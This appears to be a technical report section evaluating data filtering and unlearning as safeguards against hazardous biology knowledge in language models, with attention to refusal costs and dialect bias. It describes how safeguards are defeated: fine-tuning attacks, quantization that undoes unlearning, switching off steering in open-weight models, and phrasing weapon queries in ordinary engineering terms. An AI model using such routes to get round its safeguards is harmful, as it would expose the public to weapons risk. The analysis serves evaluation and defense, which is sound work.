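The model with the stronger filter seems to have kept less hazardous knowledge than its score on the full test suggests. It scores 15 points above chance on the full test, but only 10 points above on the 868 questions that aren't guessable, and it does no better than chance when it can't compare the options. The stronger filter's slight advantage over the weaker one on the full test comes entirely from guessable questions. On the other 868, the two models are less than a point apart, which could easily be luck with that number of questions.

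A low score can also mislead if the filter removed the texts that teach a model how multiple-choice exams work. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 documents of exam questions, after removing any that the keyword list caught. Both models gained about two points, so the filtered model's low score seems to reflect a real lack of knowledge.

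### Fine-tuning, compression and supplied text

Many published safeguards look durable because researchers attacked them only briefly. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed ten papers that tried to restore dual-use biology knowledge by fine-tuning, and four stopped after 20 steps or fewer.

An attack's learning rate matters as much as its length, as the attacks by Rosati and colleagues showed. A developer should try several rates and report the highest hazard score from any run at any step, because an attacker can keep the best result. Even *Deep Ignorance* falls a little short of this standard. O'Brien and colleagues say they made their attacks as strong as they could, but their main result averages four runs at one learning rate. For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford instead chose the rate that restored each model fastest.

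Harmless changes to a model need their own test, since ordinary fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking. Another common change is compression. To run a model on cheaper hardware, a hospital might store each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 values. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under this compression. A likely reason is that unlearning moves many weights only slightly, so rounding can return them to their earlier values. The experiments used multiple-choice questions, so it is less clear how much practical help the compressed models could give.

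It is easy to set the difficulty of the test with supplied text too low or too high. Casper thought it was probably acceptable for a scoped model to find an answer in a passage, as long as it couldn't do anything new with the subject. The open-book questions in *Deep Ignorance* mostly test whether a model can find the answer. A harder version would supply several papers and ask a question that none of them answers alone, which is closer to the help a beginner needs.

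### Hazards left off the list

Nearly all the hazard tests in *Deep Ignorance* trace back to one collection of papers. O'Brien and colleagues took the filter's blocked terms from it, fine-tuned the models on it to attack them, and used its abstracts to write the open-book questions. The exam covers the same subjects. The results are good evidence that the filter removed what it was meant to remove, but they couldn't have shown what happened to a hazard missing from the list of blocked terms.

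A developer can measure this by hiding a hazard from whoever writes the list:

1. Divide the known hazards into groups. WMDP-Bio already has six, including viral vector research and enhanced pathogens.
2. Have one person choose a group and keep it secret.
3. Have someone else write the list without any examples from that group.
4. Apply the list and test the model on the hidden group.
5. Repeat with each group in turn.

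The result is easier to interpret as a share:

coverage = (P_none − P_hidden) / (P_none − P_listed)

P_none is the score on the hidden group with no safeguard, P_hidden is the score when the blocklist omitted the group, and P_listed is the score when the blocklist included it. Suppose these are 45%, 36% and 27%. Coverage is then 9/18, so the blocklist removed half as much of the hazard when it omitted the group as when it included it. This is a rough estimate of u, the share of unlisted hazards that a filter catches, for which the earlier worked example used an invented value. For an allowlist, the developer replaces P_hidden with the allowlisted model's score, provided that the allowlist's author also didn't know about the group.

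The test overstates how well a blocklist works if the hidden group resembles the listed ones. Papers on viral vectors share a lot of vocabulary with papers on enhanced pathogens, so a keyword list built from one will catch much of the other. Hiding a whole field, such as chemistry, would better simulate an unforeseen hazard like mirror bacteria.

No published study seems to have run this comparison with both kinds of list, but several have run parts of it. The team that built WMDP withheld 122 questions, which tested for unlisted facts within listed threats. Maiwald and colleagues came closer. Removing some virus families barely affected their protein models' predictions for the rest, so a blocklist of families gave almost no protection against families that weren't on it.

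For the allowlist approach, Sasaki and colleagues tested their medical model on harmful questions left out of its training, but most of these were far from medicine. They attribute the weaker results of ordinary unlearning to harmful queries missing from its data. An experiment is still needed on a hazard that is close to the approved subject but left out of training.

Computing time is probably one reason it is missing. One training run for *Deep Ignorance* took about five days on 128 processors, and hiding each of six groups would take six more runs. A developer could use much smaller models, or begin with the filters on a deployed system, where changing the list takes minutes.

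A hidden test of skills has to use new tasks, not only new questions. *Position* (2026), an argument about how researchers use the word "unlearning", recommends testing any ability that the forgotten data could have taught, using tasks that share no prompts with that data, and comparing the result with a model never trained on the data. The aim is to match that model, not to score as low as possible.

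### Subjects next to the boundary

Tests of lost ability tend to leave out the subjects where the loss is likely to be greatest. O'Brien and colleagues measured general knowledge with 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, and harmless biology with the high-school and college biology questions. They left virology and medical genetics out of both tests because these subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio. This sensibly keeps the measurements of hazard and ability separate, but the scores don't show how much knowledge useful to a virologist the model lost.

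The loss could be considerable, judging by the list of blocked terms. A published sample of 100 includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells", "virological surveillance" and the name of an HIV drug. The stronger filter removed any document that contained two of the blocked terms.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) offers a better template. Its dataset, SUITE, sorts the topics a model should keep into 16 tiers by how close they are in meaning to the forgotten topic, five of which appear only in the final test. Other questions share words or sentence patterns with the forgotten facts, to catch a method that reacts to wording instead of meaning. Some questions test for the forgotten facts indirectly and take several steps of reasoning. A developer using an allowlist could build the same tiers outward from its approved scope.

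Evaluators also need to break down refusals by type of user. Suppose virologists send one request in every 1,000, and the system refuses half of those requests and no others. Its overall refusal rate is then 0.05%, the same rate Anthropic measured on real traffic for its least compute-intensive classifier. A system that occasionally refuses all kinds of users can have the same overall rate as one that is useless to a single profession.

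Loss of breadth is the hardest to predict. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered text. One filter, a blocklist, removed toxic text, meaning profane, explicit, insulting or threatening text. Another, an allowlist, kept pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They applied both to C4, a large collection of web pages, and tested the models on questions from many fields.

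When the toxicity filter was set to keep 76% of the text, average scores fell by 2% and scores on biomedical questions fell by 3.3%. The researchers suggest that having less data may be the cause. But that can't fully explain the drop, because average scores rose by 1.2% when the quality filter was set to keep 73%. However, the models trained with the quality filter wrote about 11% more toxic text. The filter also gave low scores to biomedical papers, academic papers and code, so a medical company that used a general quality score as its allowlist might discard the text it most needed.

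### False positives at web scale

A filter that looks precise in testing can be very imprecise on the web, because hazardous documents are much rarer there. Suppose a developer tests a filter on 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents. It flags 980 hazardous documents and 20 harmless ones, so both recall and precision are 98%.

The developer then runs the filter on 400 million web documents, of which 0.1%, or 400,000, are hazardous. At the same error rates:

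- it catches 392,000 hazardous documents and misses 8,000
- it also removes 2% of the 399.6 million harmless documents, or about 8 million
- precision is 392,000 / 8.4 million, or about 5%

Recall is still 98%, but 19 of every 20 documents removed are harmless. The developer has lost only 2% of its corpus, or 8 million documents, though the losses could be concentrated in a few subjects. If 6 million of the documents removed came from 10 million harmless ones on virology, immunology and vaccines, those subjects lost 60% of their text and everything else lost about 0.5%.

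A second classifier could review the flagged documents. If it released 90% of the harmless ones and wrongly released 5% of the hazardous ones, the developer would get back 7.2 million harmless documents and let in another 19,600 hazardous ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the hazard is.

Something like this probably happened in *Deep Ignorance*. The keyword list had a precision of 44% on the less favourable of two test sets, and it flagged 8.42% of about 410 million web documents. If 44% of those flagged documents concerned the target subject, they would make up nearly 4% of all the documents, which seems far too many.

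An allowlist makes the same kinds of error with different consequences. If a medical allowlist wrongly accepted 1% of off-topic documents, and all the hazardous ones were off topic, it would let in 4,000 hazardous documents, half as many as the blocklist missed. But it would deliberately discard nearly all of the harmless web, and it would also lose any medical page it failed to recognise.

### Whether a model must know a hazard to recognise it

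Some researchers object to removing any harmful text because they think a model can't avoid or refuse what it doesn't understand. The best evidence for this comes from toxic language.

Longpre and colleagues used a classifier trained on online comments to remove toxic documents from C4 at several thresholds, and also tried removing the least toxic documents instead. They measured how often each resulting model wrote toxic text, and how well it identified toxic text after fine-tuning for that task. The table gives changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

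| Filter | Text kept | Toxic writing | Identifying toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the least toxic documents | 92% | +16% | +1.4% |
| Classifier, moderate threshold | 76% | −35% | −1.8% |
| Classifier, strict threshold | 61% | −52% | −5.2% |
| List of offensive words | 79% | −26% | −1.8% |

Filtering reduced the models' toxic writing far more than their ability to recognise toxicity, which fell only slightly until the threshold was strict. This looks like a good tradeoff for a company that wants a polite assistant, but it is a bad one for a company that wants a content moderator, and Longpre and colleagues recommend keeping the toxic text in that case.

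Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and argued that toxic text can make even the polite assistant better. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, in shares from 0% to 25%. They then tried to make each model less toxic. One method was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for one set of prompts.

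| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic under every treatment. Strong steering damaged its general language ability quite badly. Weak steering avoided that damage and still made it less toxic than the clean model under strong steering. The benefit began to shrink once 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

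Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts than it has room for, so their directions overlap. The researchers measured the overlap of concept i as

entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of | vᵢ · vⱼ |

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the directions of two concepts, each with length 1. The value is 0 if concept i is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a tiny artificial model, a concept with few training examples was more entangled, and adding examples separated it. If toxicity is entangled with, say, informality, steering away from one also damages the other.

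The results for jailbreaks are weaker. Under strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful prompts for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean model, a gap of 15 prompts that could be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded on about 80% of prompts for both models. The models with more 4chan text had also trained on more text in total.

O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between facts and tendencies is a good reason to doubt that the finding carries over to weapons knowledge. Filtering can't remove toxicity, so developers have to control it, and control works better on a well-defined concept. A model that never read a rare technical procedure usually has no knowledge of it to control. In support of the distinction, they found that a model whose training data had been filtered for toxic and harmful text was more easily led into harmful answers by a series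 of examples in the prompt.

Recognition differs in a similar way. A model has to detect hostile meanings in familiar words to spot toxicity, but Rathi and Radford explained their refusal result by saying that a filtered model only has to detect unfamiliar words.

That explanation has a gap, because someone planning an attack can ask about fermenters, filters and air flow in ordinary engineering terms. A model that knows nothing about weapons may not recognize the purpose of the questions, while a more knowledgeable model might. If the assistant lacks the crucial facts, its failure to notice does limited harm, but an assistant with a search tool could find them. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep the hazardous knowledge out of the assistant and give it to a separate classifier that only monitors the conversation.

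This isn't possible with an open-weight model, and neither is reliable steering. Anyone who downloads the 4chan model can switch off the steering, which leaves a model more toxic than the clean one. Deliberately including weapons text to improve control would be a much worse trade-off.

### Whose text a word filter removes

To build the original version of C4, its developers dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines a sample of 100,000 excluded documents and reports that only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics.

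The researchers also estimated the dialect of each document with a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The word list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

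The dialect labels are approximate, since a model trained on tweets may misjudge a web page. The word list was also not the main reason for the imbalance. Only 0.07% of the finished corpus was in African American English, and restoring the 42% that the list removed would raise that to little more than 0.1%. Still, the filter worsened the imbalance by removing one group's writing at nearly seven times the rate of another's, and the researchers recommend against using such lists on web text.

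Longpre and colleagues later used a version of C4 without the word list and relied mainly on a classifier, which considers more than single words. When the two methods kept similar amounts of text, the classifier reduced toxic writing more than the word list did. But the classifier learned biases from people's judgements of online comments, and it flags some neutral text. For their biology filter, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model check each term, kept only terms that occurred often enough in hazardous papers, and required two matches. Token filtering can remove one passage and keep the rest of the page.

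Neither these changes nor an allowlist guarantees equal treatment. A rule that favours pages resembling Wikipedia will probably exclude most writing in dialect, even if the rule contains no offensive words. A developer using either kind of list can sort a sample of the removed documents by dialect, subject and country, which costs very little compared with a training run.

### Who bears the costs

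Different people pay for different errors, so an average over all users will hide most of them.

| Error | Who bears the cost | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model loses science next to the hazard | Vaccine researchers and gene therapists | Separate scores for virology and genetics |
| The system refuses routine security work | People who defend software, and everyone who relies on it | Refusal rates for verified defenders |
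| The filter removes writing in some dialects | Patients who describe symptoms in those dialects | Removal rates and answer quality by dialect |
| The list omits a legitimate use | Customers with unusual needs | Real requests collected after the list was written |
| A hazard remains | People who may never have used the product | The worst result under attack, and tests on hidden hazards |

Security defenders complain that attackers can switch to an unrestricted model while a company's own staff may have to use the approved one.

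Developers hear about some of these errors much sooner than others. A customer who gets a wrongful refusal will complain the same day. A patient whose dialect the model handles badly may stop using the model without complaining. A hazard left in the model may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. A developer that adjusts its list mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen it.
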